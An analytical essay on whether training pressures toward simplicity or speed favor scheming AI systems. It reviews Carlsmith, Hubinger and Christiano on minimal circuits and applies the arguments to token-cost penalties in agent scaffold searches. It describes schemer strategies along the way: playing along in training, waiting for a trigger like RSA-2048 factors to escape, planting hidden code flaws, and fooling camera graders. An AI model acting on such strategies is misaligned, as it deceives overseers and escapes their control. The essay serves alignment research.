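Almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to perform well in training. If its goal were to maximize the amount of hydrogen in the universe, for example, good performance would protect that goal from modification and might put the system in a position to pursue it later. A system that performs well without scheming in this way must aim at what the trainers specified, at reward itself, or at something that coincides with them throughout training. If training favors simple goals, it may therefore favor a schemer, because many more goals can lead to scheming and the simplest of them may be simpler than the intended goal.

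*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this argument at length, including a version that Hubinger gave in 2022. Hubinger divides a system's complexity into the complexity of its world model, its optimization procedure and its goal, and assumes that schemers differ from other systems only in the goal. Under a prior of 2^(−length), the schemer's weight would then double for each bit that a simpler goal saves.

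Carlsmith first questions what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the code that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, but that length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses to encode the algorithm, since training has to allocate a limited number of them. Parameters saved on a goal can help to earn reward elsewhere, which Carlsmith considers the best reason to expect training to favor simplicity. By this measure, a schemer may differ from a non-schemer in more than its goal, because its reasoning about when to play along and when to stop may also need parameters.

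The intended goal may also be quite simple. The argument looks strongest if trainers want something like "act in accordance with human values", and weaker if they want the system to collect gold coins.

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's simpler goal would save only a tiny share of a network's parameters, even compared with a complicated goal like honesty. If a network with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would then save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

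The true saving should be smaller still, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to fake honest behavior. Once the network's world model contains that concept, a goal only has to point to it. Carlsmith imagines a database of 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), any of which could become a goal. Pointing to one takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the easiest goal to point to would save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network.

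Carlsmith also doubts the argument's prediction about schemers' goals. If simplicity determines the goal, training on gold coins could produce a system whose goal is to maximize hydrogen, just because hydrogen is the simplest target. Most accounts of scheming instead describe goals related to the training, such as a love of gold. One could reply that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the network to represent or pursue. But the specified goal and the reward matter in training more than almost anything else, so they would become simpler too.

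Strong selection for simplicity may even weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer plays along in training to preserve its goal, so it has less reason to do so if it expects training to keep simplifying that goal anyway. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other systems, but that the advantage may be very small.

### The speed argument against it

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of thinking that a schemer has to do and an honest system can skip. The schemer must reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, which requires some idea of what training rewards and what will happen afterwards. It must also check, often and accurately enough, whether it is time to escape or seize power, without mistaking a trap for an opportunity. It may also try to undermine its developers while it is still under their control, for example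 by planting flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to hide what it did.

This reasoning uses computation that could have gone into the task. If training favors speed, either for its own sake or because wasted computation lowers the reward, the schemer is at a disadvantage. Carlsmith notes that deception generally takes more thought than honesty when someone is trying to detect it. For example, a murderer under questioning has to invent an account of the night and keep it consistent, while an innocent person can recall what happened. Still, people often deceive each other successfully, and it is easy when the deceiver is much more capable than the deceived, as when a professional poker player faces an amateur.

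People who worry about scheming mostly expect it to take little extra reasoning. A capable system might need very little thought to work out that a good score now serves its goal later. A schemer that doesn't undermine anything in the meantime can behave exactly like a system whose goal is reward until its chance comes.

Checking for that chance could also take little computation. In a well-known thought experiment by Paul Christiano, a schemer could behave well until it saw the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. It would assume that its trainers couldn't have found the factors and so couldn't fake the signal. To check them, it would only need to multiply them together. Carlsmith replies that a schemer waiting for such an obvious sign might wait too long. Meanwhile it would be doing useful work for its developers, perhaps including research on catching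 schemers.

For systems only somewhat more capable than people, Carlsmith finds it plausible that deciding to play along takes little computation, but expects that checking for a chance to escape would be hard if developers constantly monitor the system and set traps for it. He compares the system to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick citizens into joining fake coups. The amount of computation deception requires would then depend partly on how hard the developers work to detect it.

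The schemer could also save time by storing conclusions. Once it has worked out that it should do well in training, it need not work this out again for every task. Hubinger and colleagues make the more general point that a system is under less time pressure if it can save intermediate results, perhaps even from one training episode to the next. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up space, so the schemer saves time by becoming more complex. Training might also keep the stored rule "do well in training" and discard the hidden goal that led to it, since the rule alone now produces the good behavior.

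### Three programs and an exchange rate

Alignment researchers have compared three simplified programs to make the trade-off between time and space more explicit. All three contain the same planning procedure and general knowledge. The bit counts in the table are invented for illustration and cover only the parts that differ.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each task, besides the plan | Length of the stored parts |
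|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A procedure for identifying the training objective | Nothing more | 40 bits |
| Slow deceiver | A simple goal of its own, and code that combines it with planning | That playing along serves its goal, and what the training objective is | 10 + 10 = 20 bits |
| Fast deceiver | A simple goal, the honest program's procedure, and a test for whether training is over | Whether training is over | 10 + 40 + 15 = 65 bits |

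The fast deceiver is longer and slower than the honest program, though perhaps only slightly, so neither a simplicity prior nor a speed prior favors it. The same is true of the RSA-2048 schemer, because it includes a test that the honest program doesn't need, though that test may take little compute.

The slow deceiver is harder to rule out because it is slower than the honest program but also shorter. Which program is favored depends on how heavily running time is penalized relative to length. Supporters of the speed argument expect that, at most reasonable weightings, storing a useful fact adds less to the total penalty than working it out again on every task. They also propose increasing the penalty on time. Developers could do this by letting a network run only a few times per task at first, then adding passes only until performance is good enough. They have a practical reason to do something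 like this anyway, since with a fixed amount of compute, every extra pass leaves fewer tasks to learn from.

With the invented bit counts, though, Levin's measure would favor the slow deceptive program. It is 20 bits shorter, which offsets 20 doublings of running time, so the honest program scores better only if it is more than a million times faster. For the speed argument to work in such a case, training would have to penalize running time much more heavily, relative to length, than the formal speed priors do.

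The comparison also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the honest program can skip most of the slow deceiver's reasoning. For example, a customer-service chatbot with the general goal of doing whatever people seem to want would have to work out on each task that customers want courtesy, and so would a chatbot that secretly wanted paperclips. The deceiver only has to take the extra step of reasoning that pleasing customers will lead to paperclips later, and this step may become a negligible part of the total as systems get better at reasoning. Supporters reply that even a little extra reasoning counts against the deceiver if nothing offsets it. However, the deceiver could have a shorter goal, which could offset the extra reasoning.

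Another objection is that a trained network may not contain a planner that stores its goal separately. If its goals are instead spread over many habits and heuristics, training couldn't exchange one goal for another as easily as in the three programs. The comparison also leaves out the path that training takes. A network might acquire a wrong goal early, when it is too weak to deceive anyone, and keep that goal as it becomes more capable, even if an honest program would have been both shorter and faster.

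### How large the differences are

Carlsmith roughly compares the two effects. If a network performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer must spend ten of them deciding to play along before starting the task, the schemer loses about 0.1% of its computation. By the estimate for honesty, it saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. As a share of the network's resources, the loss is a thousand times larger than the saving, and Carlsmith's best guess is that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity advantage.

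This conclusion depends on treating a percentage of computation as roughly equivalent to the same percentage of parameters. Levin's measure would give the opposite result. Going from 9,990 steps to 10,000 adds only log₂(10,000/9,990), or about 0.0014 bits. A goal one bit shorter would save almost 700 times as much, and the difference between two addresses in Carlsmith's imagined database could be as much as 50 bits. The result therefore depends heavily on how actual training trades parameters against steps. Carlsmith calls the calculation "initial and hazy" and invites people who know more about network architectures to improve on it. Its estimate of the extra steps could also be too high, because a network might reason about its training in parallel with its work on the task and lose no steps.

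Both effects may be too small to matter. A training process has *slack* if its selection pressure is too weak for small differences between systems to affect the result. Carlsmith thinks that other influences, such as how much scratch space developers give the model or how early they stop training, could easily outweigh differences of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters. In that case, neither argument is much help in predicting whether training will produce a schemer.

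Developers could increase the pressure for speed, but this might make the system less useful. In the extreme, the fastest program is something like a lookup table of the training examples, which fails on anything new. Carlsmith also reports Hubinger's concern about *double descent*, a pattern in which performance on new data gets worse as networks approach the smallest size that can fit the training data, and improves again beyond it. If choosing the smallest network that fits the data amounts to choosing for speed, the pressure leads to the size at which performance on new data is worst. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has objected that current models don't fit their training data completely.

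### Maximum and average computation

Pressure for speed can apply to the maximum computation available to a system on any task, or to the average amount it uses. Researchers who have developed the speed argument call these a *max speed prior* and an *average-case speed prior*, and expect only the second to penalize deception reliably.

Suppose an honest system needs 2, 4, 6 and 10 units of computation for four tasks. A deceptive system spends 2 extra units thinking about its training on each of the three easier tasks, and none on the hardest. Both systems use a maximum of 10 units, so a max speed prior doesn't distinguish them. A limit set by the hardest task leaves spare computation on the easier ones. The honest system averages 5.5 units and the deceptive system averages 7, so an average-case prior favors the honest system.

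A smaller network or a fixed number of passes limits only the maximum computation. To reduce the average, developers could penalize the number of passes a network uses across its training tasks, or give it several points at which it can stop and answer, and reward it for stopping early. An already deceptive system might get around early stopping by delaying an essential part of the task, so that it had to keep running and gained time to think.

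The argument for the average-case prior depends partly on how its proponents define misbehavior. They count computation as misbehavior only if it doesn't improve the system's score, so it follows almost automatically that removing misbehavior saves time without lowering performance. They also have to assume that training can find the honest version, a program that does the same useful work without the misbehavior. But some of a schemer's reasoning, such as working out exactly what training rewards, could raise its score, in which case a speed prior wouldn't clearly favor removing it.

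The definition also excludes deception about what the graders can see. Suppose developers train a system to guard a diamond and judge it by camera footage. The system might learn to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. It could do this without having a hidden long-term goal or checking whether training was over. The trick earns a high score directly, and it may take less computation than guarding the diamond, so pressure for speed could make it more likely. Supporters of the speed argument accept that their reasoning doesn't cover this case.

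## Whether the fastest program can still be deceptive

An honest program may be faster than a deceptive one that does the same task, but neither is necessarily the fastest. In 2018, Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the fastest program for a task could contain a "daemon", a system that pursues its own goals and performs well only while doing so serves those goals.

### Minimal circuits

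Christiano asked this question about Boolean circuits. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate turns one or two bits into a single bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A circuit could tell whether at least two of three switches are on by testing each of the three pairs, which takes three AND gates and two OR gates. It could do the same with four gates by testing whether the first two switches are both on, or whether the third is on together with at least one of them.

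The *minimal circuit* for a problem is the circuit that solves it to a given standard with the fewest gates. Every gate runs on every input, so the number of gates also measures the computation per input. Researchers therefore use the minimal circuit to stand for the fastest program.

Christiano suspected that minimal circuits don't contain daemons. If a daemon has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could predict well without that reasoning, and so would never conclude that it should predict badly.

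Proving that the smallest circuit contains no daemon is hard, partly because nobody has precisely defined a daemon. The natural proof would show how to turn any circuit with a daemon into a smaller one without it. But a daemon's computation could be cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit.

The question also needs to exclude problems that have an agent built into them, as Christiano wanted. If the task is to simulate whatever program the input describes, and the input describes a schemer, the minimal circuit simulates a schemer. He also agreed with a comment by Wei Dai that Christiano's reasoning covers only systems that do the task as a means to something else. It doesn't rule out a system that pursues a proxy, since a proxy can save computation.

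### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that a minimal circuit can be deceptive. "Deceptive" here is broader than scheming and covers any system that does well in training and then fails in a way that serves the wrong goals.

In the formal version, a task T consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. A policy π chooses an action in each state, and V_T(π) is the total reward that it can expect on T. The argument has five steps, of which two are assumptions:

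1. *Assumption: the minimal circuit searches.* Take a collection of N tasks and the smallest circuit whose average reward over them is at least B. This circuit works by searching for a policy that suits the task it has been given, and then running that policy.
2. *Assumption: the search sometimes goes wrong.* On at least one task in the collection, the search finds and runs a policy that behaves deceptively in some state.
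3. Merge the collection into a single large task T*. Each run of T* starts in one of the N tasks, chosen at random, and stays there, with the same rewards as before.
4. The expected reward on T* is then the average over the collection, V_T*(π) = (1/N) · ΣV_T(π). A circuit reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches B on average over the collection, so the same circuit is minimal for both.
5. T* includes every state of the task on which the search went wrong. The minimal circuit for T* therefore behaves deceptively in at least one state.

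One commenter pointed out that the last three steps of the proof hold for any property, not just deception, and never use the assumption about search. For example, if the minimal circuit for the collection outputs an even number somewhere, so does the minimal circuit for the merged task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that search gives a plausible reason to believe the assumptions.

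We can expect a search because some tasks require learning. For example, a task may be to classify a picture given a set of labeled examples, which can be different every time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a circuit needs 1,000 gates to store a finished classifier for one such task and 10 million gates for a general learning procedure. With more than 10,000 tasks, the learning procedure takes fewer gates than storing the classifiers, because its size doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

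The fastest search doesn't look for the fastest model, which is the reason to expect the search to go wrong. It has to generate, run and score many candidates, and then run the winner. Suppose trying a candidate takes 100 operations. The search could accept an adequate model after 1,000 candidates, or continue to 10,000 and find one that runs in 20 operations instead of 100. Continuing would take another 900,000 operations and save 80 each time the winner runs. A penalty on the whole circuit also counts the winner's running time, but it still favors stopping early unless the circuit runs the winner more than 11,250 times.

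A search with little time will tend to find models that are easy to reach. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger expects these to be mostly models with short descriptions, so pressure for speed on the circuit becomes pressure for simplicity inside it. If simple programs tend to be deceptive, the search will tend to find deceptive ones. This step relies on the simplicity argument for scheming, which may describe only a tiny effect. But the proof needs only one bad task in a collection of any size. It addresses whether a minimal circuit can be deceptive and doesn't estimate how often one would be.

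To block the argument, developers would need a selection criterion that also governs any search inside the selected program. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts to solve it, including one that allows only circuits in which no gate sends its output to more than one place. Parts of the circuit then can't share work, so the whole can be minimal only if each part is minimal for its own job. But such a circuit has to recompute an intermediate result for each use, and the review describes this restriction as too severe for interesting problems.

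Simplicity priors may have the same difficulty. The simplest search procedure won't necessarily judge simplicity by the standard that selected it.

### Whether search is ever the fastest method

A reader commenting on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* objected that if pressure for speed removes the reasoning behind deception, it should also remove the search for a policy. A program that already contained a good policy for every task would only have to recognize the task and run the policy. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write such a program, not because it would be slow.

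Hubinger replied that stored policies require too much computation when there are enough tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. For a large enough set of functions, he doubted that any table of answers could beat gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The reader accepted that a table would fail on infinitely many inputs but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than learning. This would be hard to settle by experiment, since strong evidence suggests that finding minimal circuits is intractable.

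*Exorcizing the speed prior* (Demski, 2018) made a related argument earlier. Trying about a million candidates takes 20 doublings of running time, which a speed prior penalizes as much as 20 extra bits of program. But 20 bits are also enough to store which candidate is right, so a program that searches by brute force has no advantage over one that contains the answer.

The tie disappears when there are many tasks. Storing 1,000 such unrelated answers takes 20,000 bits, while a single search procedure can find them all with a running-time penalty of about 30 doublings, even if the running times are added together. Demski, who called the argument "very fake", also assumed that a program can avoid brute force only by storing a matching amount of knowledge. A commenter gave Gaussian elimination as a counterexample, since it is a short procedure that solves systems of linear equations exponentially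 faster than brute force.

Schmidhuber describes Levin's universal search, which tries out programs systematically, as an asymptotically fastest way of solving a single task. This description ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. A minimal circuit has no spare gates, so the result doesn't show that such a circuit would search over programs.

The objection about stored answers is more serious if "fastest" refers to running time instead of circuit size. An ordinary program can store a million answers in a table and look one up in about 20 steps, but a circuit's size includes the gates for the whole table. This is why Hubinger writes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that circuit size contains a hidden simplicity prior. If only running time counted, a large enough table would probably be faster than any learning procedure, and the assumption that the fastest program uses search would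 then be false. The argument about minimal circuits therefore does not settle whether the program with the shortest running time can be deceptive.

### What training selects for

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) is an essay about the networks people train in practice. It defines search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best. A search can be a very short program, but a network can do only a fixed amount of computation, in the essay's example at most 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. According to the essay, search is still likely in some settings, such as randomly generated mazes, where there are few regularities for a direct policy to exploit.

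John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to this definition. He uses "search" for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. People often do this by thinking about subproblems and analogies while considering few complete solutions. Wentworth's definition seems to fit Hubinger's argument better, because the argument requires only that a procedure inside the circuit arrive at a policy by some standard of its own, however many candidates it considers. Still, a network might handle most of its tasks with direct responses and never develop a general procedure.

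*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) raises another doubt. If an inner search can find a much better strategy, why couldn't training have found it with a little more effort? One possible answer is that the inner search has information that training lacked, such as the labeled pictures that come with a new task.

Gradient descent doesn't search for minimal circuits. An ordinary network passes every input through the same layers, and training doesn't usually reward it for leaving some of them unused. So neither Hubinger's argument nor a proof that Christiano was right would directly show what training will produce. Even if no minimal circuit were deceptive, a trained network could still be, because it has more computation available than a minimal circuit uses.

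### Christiano's reply

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing" negative answer to his question. Colognese defends speed penalties in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), but he also accepts that the fastest program could be deceptive if it runs a search that favors deceptive models. He considers this unlikely.

Neither of them gave up on speed-based methods. Christiano narrowed his question to whether the search for minimal circuits itself produces deception or whether the deception always comes from some other, unsafe search that the circuit runs. If selecting for low computation is safe in itself, developers could try to make that inner search select for low computation too.

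Christiano sketched how this might work. Suppose developers find a model M by a safe method. To make a long-range forecast, M runs an unsafe search for a second model, X, that does well on past data. M then reports what X predicts. The developers can't check the forecast directly, so they judge it by how M arrived at it. M could instead have used the safe method to find a different model, X*. Where X and X* disagree, an evaluator who understands the case for safe search will trust X* more. Training M on such evaluations would push it toward safe searches.

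The plan would work only if the safe method performs about as well as the unsafe one and the evaluator can tell which one M used. Christiano wrote that it was "totally unclear" whether a speed prior could be applied at every level in this way, but he found it plausible enough to keep working on.

### From circuits to scaffolds

None of these writers applied the argument to agent design search. The following is an inference from Hubinger's argument that replaces the circuit with the scaffold and the gate count with a token penalty.

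For many tasks, such as looking up a number in a spreadsheet, the adequate scaffold with the lowest penalty is a single call to a capable model. A design search with a strong enough penalty would then return little more than that call, and nearly all the reasoning would happen inside the model. The scaffold's small size would therefore be no evidence about the model's goals.

The assumption that a cheap design relies on something else to solve the problem is much safer for scaffolds than for circuits. A minimal circuit has to include every gate of any model that it finds and runs. A scaffold calls an executor that is already trained, and the design search's penalty doesn't count the computation used to train it. Whether the executor behaves deceptively on some task therefore depends on how its developer trained it. If the executor is fixed, the penalty can't affect this. If the search can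 also change the executor, it might replace a deceptive model with an honest one or the reverse, but the penalty would favor the new model for its lower price.

A scaffold could also run a search of its own. For example, a design might write prompts for five sub-agents, try each on three sample questions at 2,000 tokens per question, and give the real question to the winner. The trials would use 30,000 tokens and the winner's answer another 2,000. Dropping one sample question would save 10,000 tokens, while finding a winner that needs half as many tokens would save 4,000, counting its trials. The penalty therefore favors a less thorough selection more strongly than a winner that uses fewer tokens, as in Hubinger's argument. This changes if the design selects a sub-agent once and then uses it for 1,000 questions. The winner's answers would then use two million tokens, and almost all of the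 penalty would come from them.

Even then, the penalty would favor a sub-agent for using few tokens, regardless of its goal. The sub-agents in such a design are usually the same executor with different prompts, so choosing among them doesn't create a model with new goals, whereas the search in Hubinger's circuit might. The chosen prompt could still lead the executor to behave badly, for example by cheating on the sample questions.

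Developers should find it easier to pass a cost penalty on to the inner selection process in a scaffold than in a circuit, because in a scaffold that process is often ordinary code they can read. They could subtract token cost from each sub-agent's score there too, so that every level of the design favored agents with lower token costs. This would penalize deception only if deceptive reasoning inside a call used extra tokens or time that the penalty measures.

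## When a cost penalty is mathematically a prior

A simplicity prior multiplies a program's weight by one half for each extra bit, while a cost penalty subtracts from a design's score for each extra token. Exponentiating the score turns that subtraction into multiplication, so under certain conditions a search that penalizes cost gives the same result as one that starts with a prior in favor of low-cost designs. Most design searches don't meet these conditions exactly.

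### From a penalty to a prior

Suppose a search gives every design G a probability p(G), and tries to maximize

Σ p(G) · [U(G) − λ · C(G)] + τ · H(p)

where U is the task score, C the cost and λ the penalty coefficient. H(p) = −Σ p(G) · ln p(G) is the *entropy*. It is zero when one design has all the probability and largest when all designs are equally likely. The *temperature* τ sets how much this spread is worth. The best distribution is

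p*(G) = exp(U(G)/τ) · exp(−λ · C(G)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is to rewrite the objective as τ · ln Z − τ · D(p‖p*), where D(p‖p*) = Σ p(G) · ln(p(G)/p*(G)) is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far p is from p*. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Since Z doesn't depend on p, the objective is largest when p = p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same algebra for agents built on models whose weights the developer can't change.

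The second factor in p* has the form of a prior, because it depends only on cost and multiplies the score's contribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the fine-tuning of language models this way. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. At the optimum, a text's probability is proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(reward/β), so the original model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A cost penalty with an entropy bonus is the same objective, up to a constant, if the "original model" gives each design a weight proportional to exp(−λC/τ). The formula is much older, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from 2005 and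 2007.

Take the three designs from the earlier example, with a penalty of 4 points per unit of cost and a temperature of 2 points. The factors are relative to design A:

| Design | Score factor | Cost factor | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% correct, 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| B: 72% correct, 2 units | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 9% |
| C: 80% correct, 3 units | 148 | 0.018 | 2.7 | 67% |

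Design B, which no penalty could make the single best choice, now keeps some probability. The values in the table also depend on the temperature. At a temperature of half a point instead of 2, C gets 98%, and its cost factor falls from about 1 in 55 to 1 in 9 million, although λ hasn't changed. We therefore can't determine how strong the implied prior is from a published value of λ alone.

### What the derivation assumes

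The entropy term is essential for treating a cost penalty as a prior. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing reward without a divergence term puts all the probability on the best item. A search that keeps only its best design ranks designs but doesn't define a probability distribution over them. The ranking is compatible with every temperature, so the search doesn't imply any particular prior.

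Exponentiating the score is also a choice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(reward/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalized Bayesian update. An ordinary Bayesian update uses the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, and exponentiating accuracy divided by a temperature usually doesn't give that probability.

The entropy term also gives every design equal weight before score and cost are applied, so the result depends on what counts as a separate design. If each part of a scaffold can be one of ten kinds, there are ten times as many five-part designs as four-part ones. Unless an extra part cuts a design's weight by more than a factor of ten, the larger designs together get more of the prior than the smaller ones. Carlsmith raises a related worry about arguments that count possible schemers. A town may have ten Chinese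 restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is little help in predicting where Bob eats if he prefers Mexican food.

### How close actual searches come

AFlow, by Zhang and colleagues, uses an exponential rule to pick the parent for each new design. It spreads a fifth of the probability evenly over the candidates and divides the rest in proportion to exp(0.4 × score). *HierFlow* (2026) uses the same type of rule but spreads three tenths evenly. If a developer subtracted a cost penalty from AFlow's score, the exponential part would become the product of a score factor and a prior, with a temperature of 1/0.4 = 2.5. But the even share would still give each of AFlow's four candidates at least a 5% chance, however expensive it was. The rule also applies only during the search, which ends by returning the single best design.

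MaAS has a distribution over scaffolds and a cost penalty, but the objective Zhang and colleagues give has no entropy term, so the optimum would put all the probability on the best scaffold for each question. Any spread that remains after training comes from how the training and sampling work, and the formula for p* doesn't describe it.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMAS*, train a model to build scaffolds with probabilities proportional to a reward, which at the end of each construction is

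max(0, score − λ · cost)

This reward does define a distribution, but the cost penalty isn't a separate factor in it. Consider two designs with penalties of 0.1 and 0.3. If both score 1, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, so the design with the smaller penalty is about 1.3 times as likely. If both score 0.5, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, and it is twice as likely. If both score 0.3, the design with the larger penalty gets no probability at all. With a true prior, the ratio would be the same in all three cases. FlowMAS also adds rewards for novelty and for useful exchanges of information during construction, which change the distribution further.

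The closest match is MACA, the system that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*. MACA first estimates, from the task and the token budget, which agents and connections are likely to be useful. It treats this estimate as a prior over structures. A second model then decides which agents to call and learns from a reward of the form

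accuracy − λ · tokens − τ · D(policy‖reference)

where the reference is an even mixture of the structural prior and a frozen policy. By the derivation above, the optimal policy would be roughly the reference times exp(accuracy/τ) times exp(−λ · tokens/τ). The token penalty would then act as a second prior on top of the learned one. The two can disagree, for example if the learned prior favors a checker that uses many tokens.

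### The shape of the penalty

The formal speed priors divide a program's weight by its running time, which corresponds to a logarithmic penalty on running time. Design searches mostly use penalties of other forms. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) and the MaAS objective both subtract λ times the cost of each call, which is a linear penalty. The token penalty in SHIFT, by Sagar and colleagues, levels off as token use grows. The tables use SHIFT's version for grade-school mathematics.

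| Charge for t tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: log₂ t | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| Linear: t/1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| SHIFT: t/(t + 30,000) | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The logarithmic charge adds 3.3 bits at each step. The linear charge adds 9 units and then 90, and SHIFT's adds 0.22 and then 0.52. To compare them as priors, we can scale each one so that going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens divides a design's weight by ten. The next two steps then divide it by very different amounts:

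| Charge | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear | 10 | 10 billion | 10^100 |
| SHIFT | 10 | About 240 | About 8 |

Under the linear penalty, a design that uses very many tokens needs a very large lead in score to keep any noticeable probability. Under the logarithmic penalty, it remains competitive because each tenfold increase in tokens offsets the same lead. SHIFT's penalty rises steeply in the middle of the token range but barely at the top. Beyond a million tokens, any further increase divides the weight by at most about 1.4. SHIFT doesn't draw its designs from such a distribution, so its row shows only the prior its penalty would imply.

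The penalty's shape also determines how much one more step matters. If a new step uses 1,000 tokens, the logarithmic penalty rises by 1 bit for a design that already uses 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.014 bits for one that uses 100,000. SHIFT's penalty rises by 0.030 in the first case and 0.0018 in the second, while the linear penalty rises by the same amount in both. A linear penalty therefore still favors trimming large designs, whereas the other two mainly discourage small designs from growing.

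A penalty can have a logarithm in its formula without its total growing logarithmically. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a model that calls one agent at a time. The penalty for step t is F · log(1 + t/φ), where φ is the maximum number of steps and F reflects the computation used. With φ = 4 and F = 1, the four steps add 0.22, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.69. The total is 1.88, more than eight times the penalty for the first step. Each step adds more than the one before, whereas under a speed prior each would add less.

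### What counts as a simple scaffold

A simplicity prior needs a measure of description length, and a scaffold offers several: the number of agents or tools, the length of the prompts, and the length of the code that connects them. These can disagree with each other and with speed. In this invented example, the question and answer add 1,000 tokens to every call:

| Scaffold | Agents | Prompts | Code | Tokens per question |
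|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a long manual | 1 | 8,000 tokens | 5 lines | 9,000 |
| Solver and checker, ten rounds | 2 | 400 tokens | 10 lines | 24,000 |
| Chain of five specialists | 5 | 1,000 tokens | 15 lines | 6,000 |

The single agent has the fewest parts and the least code. The solver and checker have the shortest prompts but use the most tokens, because a loop takes only a line or two to write and may run many times. The chain has the most agents and the longest code but uses the fewest tokens. A penalty on the number of agents would therefore favor the single agent, a penalty on prompt length would favor the solver and checker, and a penalty on tokens would favor the chain.

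A long prompt makes a scaffold less simple and increases its token use, since the executor rereads the prompt at every call. But a longer prompt can save tokens elsewhere. SHIFT can add instructions such as "Provide a direct, concise analytical answer", which lengthen the prompt by a few words but could shorten the answer by hundreds.

SHIFT's results show that a scaffold's parts and its token use are only loosely connected. Scaffolds with four or more agents used 3 times as many tokens as single agents on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 19 times as many on grade-school mathematics. Scaffolds with every tool consumed 8 times as many tokens as those with none on MBPP, and 212 times as many on the financial documents of OfficeQA. Scaffolds with two or more extra instructions used only 2 to 4 times as many tokens. These comparisons are between different scaffolds, so those that differ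 in one part may also differ in others.

Scaffolds with fewer parts weren't reliably better either. Always choosing the candidate with the fewest agents helped on HotpotQA but failed on OfficeQA, where larger scaffolds were far more accurate.

Description length also depends on the language used. SHIFT builds a scaffold from at most ten actions, chosen from a list of 40. Specifying one action takes at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, and adding a verifier is a single action. In a search that writes designs as code, the verifier's instructions could take 500 characters, or about 4,000 bits of plain text. A simplicity prior would barely penalize the verifier in SHIFT's language but would penalize it heavily in code. AFlow's ready-made operators also keep descriptions short, since one short line of code can call a whole review-and-revise procedure.

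Developers can reward simplicity and speed separately. *COLLATOR* (2026) has one coefficient for a token-efficiency bonus and another for structural cost. While learning which connections are useful, MACA penalizes the expected number of connections, another measure of simplicity. FlowMAS instead discourages redundancy, whatever the scaffold's size, by rewarding agents for sending different messages to the same later step. Three checkers would get no reward for identical comments and the full reward for unrelated ones.

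### A penalty that evidence doesn't outweigh

In Bayesian updating, the prior counts once and every new observation adds evidence, so enough evidence can outweigh any prior that isn't zero. Carlsmith gives an example with invented numbers, in which 2^100 goals lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each training step can halve the possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million steps.

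A penalty on average cost doesn't fade in this way. Suppose one design scores 2 points more than another but has a penalty 3 points larger. Testing both on more tasks makes these figures more precise, but the first design stays one point behind. Adding up scores instead of averaging them doesn't change this, because the costs add up too. A penalty applied on every task behaves more like part of the evidence than like a prior. It would fade only if the developer penalized each design once, for example for its number of agents, while adding up its scores across tasks.

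The formal speed priors lie in between. A program runs longer as it prints more of the sequence, but the penalty is the logarithm of its running time. For a program that takes a fixed time per symbol, the penalty rises by only one bit each time the sequence doubles in length.

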